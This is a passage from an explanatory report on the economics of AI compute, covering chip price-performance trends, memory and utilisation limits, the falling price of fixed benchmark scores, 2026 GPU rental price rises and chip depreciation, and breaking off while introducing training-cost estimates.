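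Epoch AI's figure for the GB300 matches the chip's 4-bit speed. At its 8-bit speed, the GB300 would be about 130 times as fast as the P100 and offer about 24 times the speed per dollar. It would also offer less speed per dollar than the GB200, which has about the same 8-bit speed and costs less. Some of the GB300's extra cost is for memory, which TPP doesn't measure. Refitting the trend to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, with the GB300 scored at 8 bits, gives growth of about 40% a year instead of 49%.

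Both scores are valid, because a company that runs its models at 4 bits gets the higher speed, while one that needs 8 bits does not. But about nine percentage points of the headline rate depend on how buyers use a single chip.

The adjustment is too strict in one respect. If a developer can do the same job with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, switching doubles the useful work the chip does, but TPP does not count this gain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of how many chips each company has sold, instead compares chips by their 8-bit operations alone. The two methods rank most chips similarly.

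### Nvidia's margin and the price of in-house chips

By the 2026 measure, Google's and Amazon's own chips look like much better value than Nvidia's. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much speed per dollar as Nvidia's H100, Amazon's Trainium2 gave 4.4 times as much, and Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much. Much of the advantage over Nvidia comes from what Epoch AI counts as the price. An Nvidia chip's price includes Nvidia's profit, while a TPU's price is what Google pays Broadcom, which helps design the chip and arranges its production. The TPU price therefore includes Broadcom's profit but none for Google.

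According to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*, production costs are about 20% of the chip's price, so Nvidia's gross margin is about 80% and the buyer pays roughly five times what the chip costs to make. A supplier with a 50% margin would charge twice the production cost. If two chips had the same speed and production cost but were sold at these two margins, their measured price-performance would differ 2.5-fold, which is about the gap between the TPU v6e and the GB300. The 50% margin is hypothetical, but the example shows that margins alone could produce a gap of this size.

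The 80% overstates Nvidia's overall profit margin. Epoch AI points out that the production cost leaves out research and software, and that most Blackwell chips reach customers inside larger systems, which probably have lower margins.

Google gets more speed for each dollar it spends on its own chips. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports Google's claim that its newer Ironwood TPU costs it about 44% less to own than a GB200 server. A customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin, so they get less of the benefit.

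In 2026 Google and Broadcom began selling TPUs to outside companies. Epoch AI plans to average in the prices these customers pay, so the measured price-performance of TPUs could fall without the chips changing. This will matter more as TPU sales grow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same computing speed), double the previous quarter's total.

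So far, in-house chips have raised the average level of price-performance but have barely affected its growth. The TPU v6e and Trainium2 together made up only 5% of spending in late 2025. Price-performance grows by about 48% a year in a trend fitted to Nvidia's five main product lines in the data (the A100, H100/H200, H20, GB200 and GB300), compared with 49% for all chips.

Changes in Nvidia's margin can affect the trend more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, put the gross margin on the H100 at over 85% in 2024. At 85%, a chip sells for 6.7 times its production cost, and at 80% for five times. A fall from 85% to 80% would therefore raise measured price-performance by a third without any technical progress. The two estimates come from different methods, so they don't establish that the margin fell. But Epoch AI assumes that the H100's price dropped from $30,000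 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Together with inflation, that drop raises the same chip's speed per dollar by 25%.

### What reconciles the rates

Most of the difference between the studies disappears when they count the same kind of arithmetic. For 32-bit arithmetic, the estimates for broad sets of GPUs are all around 30% a year: 33% in Epoch AI's 2022 study, 31% in Del Sozzo and colleagues' study and 27% to 32% from Baily and colleagues. Estimates that include Tensor Cores and numbers with fewer bits are higher. Del Sozzo and colleagues get 41%, and Epoch AI's 2026 data give 40% or 49%, depending on how one scores the GB300.

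Adjusting for inflation raises the estimated rate of improvement by a few percentage points. If general prices rose by 2.5% a year, about the US average over the period, the unadjusted 41% from Del Sozzo and colleagues becomes 44%. The size of the adjustment depends on the price index. Rahman's estimate uses an index for the data industry, whereas Our World in Data uses consumer prices, on the grounds that they show what else the money could have bought.

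Epoch AI's two estimates for GPUs used in machine learning don't fit this pattern, since both are about 40% a year at 32 bits. But their intervals are wide, roughly 25% to 57% for the 2022 estimate and 27% to 54% for the 2023 one, so either is compatible with 30% or with 49%.

The difference in time periods is harder to resolve. Epoch AI's 49% covers three years and one change of chip generation. The rate was 6% before mid-2024 and about 100% after it. The 90% interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling the twelve quarters, so it doesn't account for the possibility that these three years were unusual, and the long-run rate is more uncertain than the interval suggests. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated in November 2026, still gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s and describes Blackwell as continuing that pattern. Both figures can be correct if the recent growth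 is a burst within a slower trend, but three years of data are too few to show whether it is.

The prices are also uncertain. Del Sozzo and colleagues left a third of their GPUs out of the per-dollar trends because they found no reliable price, and they call the release price of such chips "more of a theoretical economic notion". Where Epoch AI had no release price for a chip in 2023, it estimated one from Google Cloud's rental prices on a single day, assuming a two-year life and a 40% profit for the cloud company. Price estimates conflict even for the H100. Huang said that Nvidia had sold 4 million H100s and H200s outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each, but Epoch AI's analysis of Nvidia's accounts points to nearly $30,000.

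Such errors affect short series most. If the price of the newest chips is 20% too high or too low relative to the oldest, an annual growth rate measured over three years changes by about nine percentage points, but one measured over eighteen years changes by only one or two. But long series include gains that designers can make only once. In the figures from Del Sozzo and colleagues, Tensor Cores and 16-bit circuits account for most of the difference between 31% and 41% a year. A forecaster who extends the higher rate into the 2030s assumes that designers will find further gains of the same size, although AI chips already work with numbers of only 4 bits.

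## What does a peak-speed figure leave out?

The growth rates so far all use a chip's top speed, which assumes that its arithmetic circuits are always busy. In practice they are idle much of the time. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* quotes a warning from SemiAnalysis that peak numbers are "almost never reached in real-world workloads". The idle share changes from one generation of chips to the next, because memory, the links between chips and software all improve at different rates. As a result, the speed chips reach in practice grows at a different rate from their top speed.

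### Waiting for memory

A chip stores a model's weights (the numbers developers set by training the model) in memory outside the processor. The chip has to copy a weight from that memory before multiplying by it. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can copy per second.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a simple model uses all its weights for each token. Each weight requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, and an 8-bit weight fills one byte. Nvidia's H100 can do 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second but copy only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory, which is roughly 590 operations for every byte. A chip serving a single user would therefore use about 0.3% of its arithmetic speed, because its arithmetic units would be idle most of the time while weights were copied.

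Operators reduce this problem by serving many users at once. The chip then copies each weight once and uses it for every request in the batch, so about 300 simultaneous requests would keep the H100's arithmetic units busy. However, each user gets tokens more slowly. Reading a prompt uses the arithmetic units more fully than writing an answer, because the chip can process many of the prompt's tokens together.

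Batching solves only part of the problem because the chip also keeps a KV cache for each user, which stores intermediate results from the text so far to avoid processing it again. Users with different texts can't share these results, and the cache grows with the length of the text, so a few long sessions can take up memory that could serve many short ones.

AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, have especially long sessions. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a hardware test based on real sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. In the last step of an example session, the chip takes 234,900 tokens from the cache, reads 1,600 new ones and writes 390.

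Memory has improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the size and bandwidth of memory on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 3.29 to 3.41 years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. At these rates, speed grows about 127-fold in ten years and bandwidth about 8-fold. Suppose a job needs an hour of arithmetic and an hour of copying data to and from memory, and the chip does both at the same time. Ten years later, the arithmetic takes 28 seconds but the copying takes seven and a half minutes, so the whole job runs only about 8 times as fast.

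Engineers call this gap the "memory wall". Epoch AI's 2023 study found a smaller gap, partly because it measured speed at 32 bits. In that study, bandwidth doubled every 4.1 years and speed every 2.3. High-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia began to put in its data-centre GPUs in 2016, has eased the problem because it has a much wider connection to the processor than the cheaper memory in gaming cards. Shorter numbers have also helped, since a chip can copy a 4-bit weight in half the time it takes to copy an 8-bit one.

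### Utilisation, networking and software

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that a job achieves. Well-tuned jobs typically reach 35% to 50%, and others as little as 10% to 20%. A buyer who gets 20% pays twice as much per useful operation as one who gets 40% from the same chip.

Leading models are too large for one chip, so operators divide them among several, which have to exchange results for every token. Slow links leave the arithmetic idle just as slow memory does. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026), an essay from a venture capital firm, cites SemiAnalysis's measurements of Nvidia's B200 running the model DeepSeek R1. In a standard server with eight GPUs, each B200 produced 941 tokens a second. In a rack that linked 72 GPUs, each produced 4,130, or 4.4 times as many. (The gain per dollar is smaller if a GPU in such a rack costs more.)

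Software can make an even bigger difference. In February 2026, according to Wing, AMD's MI355X produced 192 tokens a second with the model Qwen3.5. In May the same chip produced 3,660, after programmers made three changes to an open-source program for running models. The software probably suited the chip very badly in February, so this nineteenfold gain isn't typical. Still, a buyer could not have learned about the problem from the chip's specifications. Google Cloud warns that a model designed for one generation of Nvidia's GPUs might not make full use of the next generation, or of AMD's chips.

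Google's advantage over Nvidia also looks much smaller in measured performance than in peak speed. By peak speed, Google's TPU v6e gave about 2.5 times as much per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that when SemiAnalysis ran a Qwen model at 8 bits on Google's newer Ironwood TPU, it got up to 50% more performance per dollar than from Nvidia's B200 and B300. The two comparisons involve different chips, and the first uses what Google pays its supplier, so they don't show how much of the peak-speed advantage is lost in use.

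### When peak speed understates progress

Memory and networking can also improve faster than arithmetic for a time, and a measure of arithmetic speed alone then misses some of the progress. Epoch AI built its Inference Performance Index to correct this. (Inference means running a model after it has been trained.) The index rates chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced it in November 2026.

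Combining the index with chip sales data gives an estimate of how much AI use the chips can support. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of 8-bit speed could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

This need not contradict the memory wall, because Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend is for individual GPUs over 18 years, while Li's figures cover all the chips sold, over a single year. Buyers had recently been moving to chips that have more memory and work in larger groups. A count of 8-bit operations doesn't include the GB300's extra memory, for example.

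Any such estimate depends on what we assume the chips are doing. In a related calculation, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* assumed that all of Nvidia's GB200s and GB300s ran one model, Kimi K2.6, in racks of 72, and that users expected at least 35 tokens a second. It modelled ordinary requests as 8,000 tokens of input and agents' requests as 25,000 or 128,000, each with 1,000 tokens of output. Longer inputs put more strain on memory, so an improvement in memory can matter a lot for agents but little for short questions. The 4.6-fold growth is for agents, and growth for other uses may have been slower.

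Tests on real systems avoid some of these assumptions and measure the effect of software as well. SemiAnalysis runs its tests continuously on more than 1,000 chips. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, measures how many agents a system can serve per megawatt while meeting set response speeds. Both tests of agent work are too new to show a long-run trend.

### The price of a fixed test score

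Another approach ignores the chips and asks how much it costs to get an answer of a given quality. *The Price of Progress*, from November 2025, does this with scores on three tests: GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions), a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). MIT FutureTech recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to October 2025, and took the cheapest provider for each model. It then multiplied the price per token by the number of tokens the model had used on each test. The equation is

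log(price) = β₀ + β₁ logit(score) + β₂t

where price is the cost of running the whole test and t is the date. The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches out the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain or lose. β₂ is the rate at which the price changes for models with the same score. The main estimates leave out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price, because a cost-conscious user would have no reason to choose it.

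By this measure, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Including every model cut the rate by almost half. The evidence is best for GPQA Diamond, with 138 prices for 93 models. SWE-bench Verified had only 21 prices for 19 models, and the uncertainty is so large that the data are consistent with no progress.

Prices can fall because hardware gets cheaper, because models need less computation, or because competition reduces profits. To separate these causes, the study looks at open-weight models, which any company can download and offer to customers. Competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the GPUs that run them. The study then divides the fall in their prices by Rahman's estimate of hardware improvement, about 30% a year. This leaves a factor of about 3 a year, which the study attributes to better algorithms.

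That factor is a residual, so it also includes whatever the hardware estimate misses. Faster links between GPUs, larger batches and better software for running models would all count as algorithmic progress, although some of these improvements come from hardware. Using open-weight models may not fully remove the effect of competition, if the companies that host them have also cut their margins.

Testing has not become cheaper overall, even though the price of reaching a given score has fallen. The cost of running GPQA Diamond rose over the period, and the average cost of running SWE-bench Verified stayed about the same. This is because users have spent the savings on better answers from newer models, which are larger and write more text as they reason.

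### From 9-fold to 900-fold a year

Epoch AI had earlier found a much wider range. It tracked the lowest price at which later models could match the scores of leading models on six tests. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on advanced science questions fell 40-fold a year.

The two studies measure different prices. Epoch AI used the price per token, but a reasoning model may write many times more tokens to answer the same question, so an answer can be expensive even when the price per token is low. *The Price of Progress* also starts later, which leaves out the first years of the market, and has almost ten times as many models per test. When a test has few models, a single cheap release can greatly change the slope.

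The rate of price decline also depends on how recently a model first reached a given score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. On average the price fell 13-fold a year, but the rate was 75-fold a year just after a model first reached the score and only 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

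Their main example falls in that early phase. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, its GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop, or roughly 80-fold a year.

This pattern probably explains much of the range in Epoch AI's figures, where the fastest falls were all recent. It also fits the results in *The Price of Progress*, where the price of achieving the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The highest scores were the newest, so their prices were still in the fast phase. A forecaster who extends a 900-fold or even a 31-fold annual fall for several years assumes that the fast phase will last, but the evidence so far is that it doesn't.

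All these studies use test scores to represent the quality of a model's work. Developers can tune a small, cheap model to do well on familiar kinds of test questions, so the price of reaching a given score may fall faster than the price of equally good work in practice. A user may also have to pay for repeated attempts and for someone to check the results. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an "imperfect proxy" and say their figures are not exact.

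### How much of the fall comes from hardware?

If price-performance based on chip specifications grows by 30% to 49% a year, better chips explain only a small part of the fall in prices. They would account for a factor of at most 1.8 in the 725-fold drop between o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows hardware's share on a logarithmic scale, so the contributions of the different factors add up to the total.

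| Estimate | Yearly fall in the price of a fixed score | Hardware's share at 30% a year | Hardware's share at 49% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Price of Progress*, low end | 5-fold | 16% | 25% |
| *The Price of Progress*, high end | 10-fold | 11% | 17% |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 10% | 16% |

Hardware therefore accounts for roughly a tenth to a quarter of the fall, and the rest comes from better models, better software and lower margins. Hardware's share is higher for abilities that are no longer new. For example, the price of achieving the lowest scores on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.7-fold a year, and cheaper computation could explain half to three quarters of that fall.

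These shares count only peak speed, so they may be too low. Epoch AI's data on chip sales imply that speed per dollar grew about 40% a year if the GB300 is scored at 8 bits. Multiplied by the 1.8-fold gain in agent work per unit of 8-bit speed, that growth becomes about 2.5-fold a year, which would account for 40% of a tenfold fall in price. That share is probably too high for the tests in these studies. It combines figures from different years, and the index measures long agent sessions, while GPQA Diamond consists of short multiple-choice questions.

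## Why did renting a chip become dearer in 2026?

The price of achieving a given AI test score kept falling in 2026, but the price of renting AI chips rose. In October 2025, a one-year contract for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, cost about $1.70 an hour per chip. By March 2026, the price had risen 38% to $2.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

### Three years of H100 rents

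SemiAnalysis gets its contract prices from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers, sellers and "neoclouds", which are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The price history published with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* goes back to 2023. The ranges exclude the lowest 25% and highest 25% of prices.

| Period | One-year contract | Midpoint | On-demand | Composite index |
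| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 | – | – |
| 2024 Q2 | $2.20–2.50 | $2.35 | $3.90 | $4.77 |
| 2024 Q4 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 | $2.85–3.15 | $3.91 |
| 2025 Q2 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 | $2.50–3.00 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 | $2.20–3.00 | $2.82 |
| February 2026 | $1.80–2.35 | $2.08 | sold out | $2.83 |
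| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 | sold out | $2.80 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 | sold out | – |

The one-year rent for an H100 fell by 44% between early 2023 and October 2025, or about 21% a year. Most observers expected it to keep falling because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips did the same computation more cheaply, so H100 owners would have to cut their rents to keep customers. This reasoning holds only if everyone who wants a Blackwell chip can get one. When there are too few, the remaining customers bid for older chips, and the H100's rent depends on what they are willing to pay.

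When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half the providers it asked had none available. Some tenants were dividing up their clusters and subletting them.

Ornn, a platform for trading computing time, reported H100 rental prices of $2.69 an hour in early August 2026 and $3.28 on 7 September, according to the Korean news report by 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Ornn's index tracks completed rentals, so its figures don't continue the one-year series. Other chips also became more expensive during the autumn. The table shows Ornn's prices beside the advertised prices that Sarı (2026) collected in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Ornn's prices for 23 November come from the Chinese report by SpaceX资讯 (2026), *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*.

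| Chip | Ornn, 7 September | Ornn, 23 November | Advertised on-demand median, early November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 (2020) | – | – | $1.94 |
| H100 | $3.28 | – | $3.92 |
| H200 | $4.56 | $6.53 | $4.61 |
| B200 | $6.75 | $9.07 | $7.99 |
| B300 | – | $10.87 | $9.32 |

### Why the indices disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in rental terms. An on-demand customer can start and stop at any time. A spot customer usually pays less, but the provider can take the chip back at short notice. A contract customer commits for months or years and often pays some of the rent in advance (SemiAnalysis's contract prices assume 25%). Sarı found that in November 2026 the typical spot price for recent chips was about 46% below the same provider's on-demand price. That discount can disappear in a shortage. SemiAnalysis reported that in early 2026 customers were competing to pay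 Amazon $14 an hour for B200s on spot terms.

On-demand prices also react slowly because a provider typically sets one price and keeps it for months. When demand rises, its chips sell out before the price changes, so SemiAnalysis treats the share of chips in use as a better day-to-day sign of demand than the posted price.

The composite index in the first table fell from $2.84 to $2.80 between October 2025 and March 2026, while the one-year contract price rose by 38%. Someone who followed only the composite would have missed the shortage. The index is an hourly weighted average of prices from many clouds and marketplaces, with the most weight on the largest cloud companies. SemiAnalysis rejects implausibly large jumps, carries old prices forward when a source misses an hour, and blends in the survey results gradually. These rules protect the index from data errors but also make it slower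 to reflect a real change.

In mid-October 2026, two measures of the hourly price of renting an H100 differed by 79 cents. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared an index of completed rentals, at $2.74, with a median advertised price of $3.53. The index covers only neoclouds and gives large rentals more weight. The median counts 36 listings from 34 providers equally, whether or not anyone pays the advertised price.

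In November, customers paid more for newer chips than the median advertised price. Ornn's price for completed H200 rentals was 42% above the advertised median, and its B200 price was 14% above. This is probably because many of the cheap listings had no chips available to rent. Only 15% of the B200 listings in Sarı's data, and 10% of those for the B300, showed confirmed availability. Advertised prices also varied widely. An H200 cost $2.09 an hour at Beam, a small provider, and $13.78 at Microsoft.

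Transaction indices also differ from one another. The index in EconoTimes' comparison had risen by 4.6% in 30 days, which put it at about $2.62 in mid-September, while Ornn's price on 7 September was $3.28. Either the rental price fell by a fifth in little more than a week or the two indices were tracking different rentals.

Changes in the mix of chips can distort a long price series. Sarı's median for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, but two of the group's four models, the B300 and the RTX 5090, came out only in 2025, so much of the increase comes from adding new models. The price of a single model on fixed terms is a better guide, so the one-year H100 contract is the most useful series here. One weakness is that it depends on a survey by a firm that sells rental data and helps to arrange rentals.

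These indices show what a new or renewing customer would pay, not the average rent that all customers pay. A company that signed a three-year contract in 2024 still pays the 2024 price.

### What a year's rent has to cover

An H100 rented out all year, around the clock, brings in about $14,900 at $1.70 an hour and about $20,600 at $2.35. Epoch AI puts the chip's 2025 purchase price at $26,000, so a year's rent rose from 57% to 79% of that price. These percentages overstate how profitable the business is, because the owner has other costs too.

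For an investment in chips to break even,

yearly rent = purchase price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value) + running costs

where the loss of value is the fraction of the purchase price that the chip loses in resale value each year. Suppose an H100 with its share of the server and network costs $35,000, and electricity, space and staff cost $4,000 a year. (These are round numbers for illustration.) Suppose also that the equipment loses its value evenly over its life. The costs in the first year are then:

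| | Six-year life, 7% interest | Three-year life, 7% interest | Three-year life, 15% interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interest | $2,450 | $2,450 | $5,250 |
| Loss of value | $5,830 | $11,670 | $11,670 |
| Running costs | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Total | $12,280 | $18,120 | $20,920 |
| Break-even rent per hour | $1.40 | $2.07 | $2.39 |

At $1.70 an hour, the owner makes a profit if the chip lasts six years but loses money if it lasts three. At $2.35, even a three-year life is profitable, as long as financing is cheap and the chip is never idle. If it is idle a fifth of the time, yearly income drops to $16,500 and the owner again loses money over three years.

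The two interest rates are realistic. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, a large neocloud, pays 7% interest on 96% of its debt, while buyers of its newer bonds want returns of 15% to 16%.

These costs determine whether another chip is worth buying, but not the rent on one that is already running. Its owner has already paid for it and gains from any rent above the running costs, so in a glut the rent can fall far below the break-even level. In a shortage it can rise far above that level, because new chips take months to arrive. The 2026 rise could therefore have happened without any increase in the cost of owning an H100.

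### Agents, memory and too few new chips

SemiAnalysis attributes the increase mostly to demand, especially from AI agents. Its main evidence is Anthropic's annualised revenue, which rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $25 billion a quarter later as demand for Claude Code grew rapidly. Image and video generators and open-weight models also added to demand.

SemiAnalysis also argued that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. The evidence for this is thinner because it comes mostly from the firm's own experience with the tools. An economist at Ramp, quoted in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026), said that by November the heaviest business users of AI were slowing their spending the most.

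On the supply side, memory became very expensive. SemiAnalysis expected contract prices in the first quarter of 2026 to be about four times as high as a year earlier for LPDDR5 and about five times as high for DDR5, two common types of memory chip. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, to protect their profits. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres because the rents they expected no longer justified the investment. This kept competing chips off the market, which raised the rent of H100s already in data centres, even though dearer memory didn't add to their cost.

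The chips themselves were also scarce because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures them for Nvidia, could not make enough. By spring, customers had booked all the computing capacity due to come online before August or September. AI laboratories renewed their contracts for older chips, so few H100s came back on the market. Neoclouds hurried to buy hardware before prices rose further, which made the shortage worse.

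Long contracts with large buyers probably made the price swing larger. *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's later finding that, for most of 2026, nearly all new capacity went into contracts of up to five years with large laboratories and cloud companies, which could raise money more easily. Everyone else had to compete for what was left, and in such a small market a modest overall shortage of chips can raise rents sharply.

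The price of new systems is going up too. *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Fortune in August, says that companies building Nvidia-based servers for Microsoft, Google and Oracle have told them to expect increases of more than 15% in many cases. The increases apply to systems shipped from early 2027, and the report attributes them to the cost of memory, which comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. These increases came too late to explain the rise in rents in the spring. In the example above, a 15% higher purchase price would add 14 to 29 cents an hour to the break-even rent, much less than the 65-cent rise in the H100's rent.

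### The first falls

Rents on the newest chips began to fall in the autumn. By 23 November, Ornn's B300 price was 24% below its October peak, its H200 price was 16% below a peak reached less than two weeks earlier, and its B200 price was down 8.8%. 凤凰网 reports that SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of these contracts.

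SemiAnalysis attributes the drop to new supply. Nvidia is working with several neoclouds to bring more than 600 megawatts of capacity online, most of it for contracts of one to three years. SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI business, is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer some of it on short-term contracts. New US export rules have also left vacant about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had been renting.

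SpaceX had already cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, according to SpaceX资讯. That is about what it charges Anthropic and Google for large quantities, so small customers no longer pay extra for scarcity. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who say some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out their spare chips.

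In response to SemiAnalysis's figures, Musk said that rents are falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs with slower networks, and that large, well-connected clusters are still getting much more expensive. Musk rents out GPUs, so he benefits from high rents, but SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s from others at the time, for immediate use. Other prices suggest that rents did not collapse across the board. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B200's price rose by 4.7% to $9.52 in the week to 28 November. The H100 and H200 also rose that week.

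### How many years does a chip earn money?

The rise in rents bears on a dispute about how companies account for chips. A company spreads the cost of its chips over the years it expects to use them, which accountants call depreciation, instead of subtracting it all from profit in the year it buys them. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and assumes they will last six years, it records a cost of $10 billion a year. If it assumes three years, it records $20 billion a year, and its reported profit is $10 billion lower in each of the first three years.

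In 2025 Michael Burry, an investor who bets on share prices falling, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips last longer than they do. His argument is strongest if Nvidia's new chips quickly make the old ones poor value, because a chip can work for six years and still earn very little in the last three. Until late 2025 the rental data gave this view some support. If the H100's rent had kept falling by 21% a year, it would have dropped from $3.05 in early 2023 to about 75 cents six years later, leaving the owner little after paying for electricity and space.

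Nvidia's Jensen Huang answered that the company's chips are durable, productive assets that many customers want to rent. Nvidia sells the chips, so rental data are better evidence than his statement. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rent they had agreed two or three years earlier, with some of the new contracts running to 2028. An H100 put into service in 2023 and rented until 2028 would have earned money for about five years. Even the A100, released in 2020, had a median advertised rent of $1.94 an hour in November 2026.

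These facts are evidence against a three-year life for chips bought in 2022 and 2023. They are weaker evidence about chips bought now, because the shortage that kept the H100 valuable may not last. SpaceX is asking about $5 an hour, from early 2027, for the H200s that Anthropic gave up. That is 23% below Ornn's price in late November, but still above the price in September.

The lower prices of long contracts also suggest that the market expects rents to fall. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months pay about $40 million a year per megawatt, while five-year contracts at several companies pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can run about 24,000 GB300s, or 480 per megawatt. If all of these contracts were for GB300s, the short ones would pay about $9.50 an hour per chip and the five-year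 ones between $2.30 and $4.45.

Some of that gap exists because a cloud company with a five-year contract can borrow more cheaply and doesn't risk having idle chips, so it will accept a lower rent. The contracts may also cover different chips and services. But a gap this large would be hard to explain if both sides expected today's short-term rents to last for five years.

A buyer in 2027 will base the price of a used chip on the rent it can earn from then on, which depends on how many newer chips are available by that time. High rents in 2026 therefore don't establish what the chip will be worth. Burry's accusation was about the chips' whole life, and the H100s that cloud companies installed in 2023 won't be six years old until 2029.

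### Is computation still getting cheaper?

The rent for an H100 fell by about 21% a year until October 2025, then rose by 41% in six months. Over the whole period from early 2023 to April 2026, it fell by only about 8% a year. Because the H100's speed is fixed, its rent is the price of a fixed amount of computing speed. For companies that bought chips, Epoch AI estimates that the speed a dollar bought grew by 49% a year over roughly the same years, which is equivalent to a 33% yearly fall in price.

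Switching to a newer chip helped renters less than one would expect from the purchase figures. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 with 8-bit numbers. At Ornn's prices for 7 September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28, and the same 8-bit speed on a B200 cost $2.97, about a tenth less. By 23 November that speed on a B200 cost $3.99. A customer who rented an H100 on the first date and a B200 on the second therefore paid more for each calculation, although the B200's better handling of memory could make up for that in some jobs.

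AI services became cheaper in 2026 even as GPU rents rose. Phillips reports that cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic made token prices plunge. Better models and software can keep lowering the price of an answer while chips get more expensive, but sellers can accept lower profit margins only for a time.

Purchase prices are the better guide for forecasts over a decade, because high rents encourage companies to build more capacity, as they had begun to do by late 2026. Over a year or two, a developer that has to rent extra chips can afford less computation than the purchase trend implies. The historical series can't show how often this has happened before. Even Nordhaus's long record uses fixed rates of interest and depreciation, so it would not reflect a temporary shortage that raised rents.

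## What does it cost to train a leading AI model?

Developers of leading AI models seldom publish their training costs. Outsiders estimate them from the number of chips used, how long they ran and the cost of each chip for that time. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) does this for 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. By the paper's preferred method, the most expensive was OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million, followed by Google's Gemini Ultra at $30 million.

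### Charging a run for its share of the chips

A company that buys chips to train one model can use them again for the next, so only part of their price should count towards the first model's cost. Cottier and colleagues count the value that the chips lose during the training run, called the amortised cost.

The calculation starts with chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. BigScience, a research collaboration, reported about 1.16 million chip-hours for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. That is roughly 126 days on 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Each chip averaged 150 trillion FLOP/s, so the total was 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP. When a developer doesn't report chip-hours, Cottier and colleagues often estimate them by dividing the estimated total computation by the speed the chips probably reached.

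The next step is the price of a chip with its share of the surrounding equipment:

cost per chip = chip price × server factor × network factor

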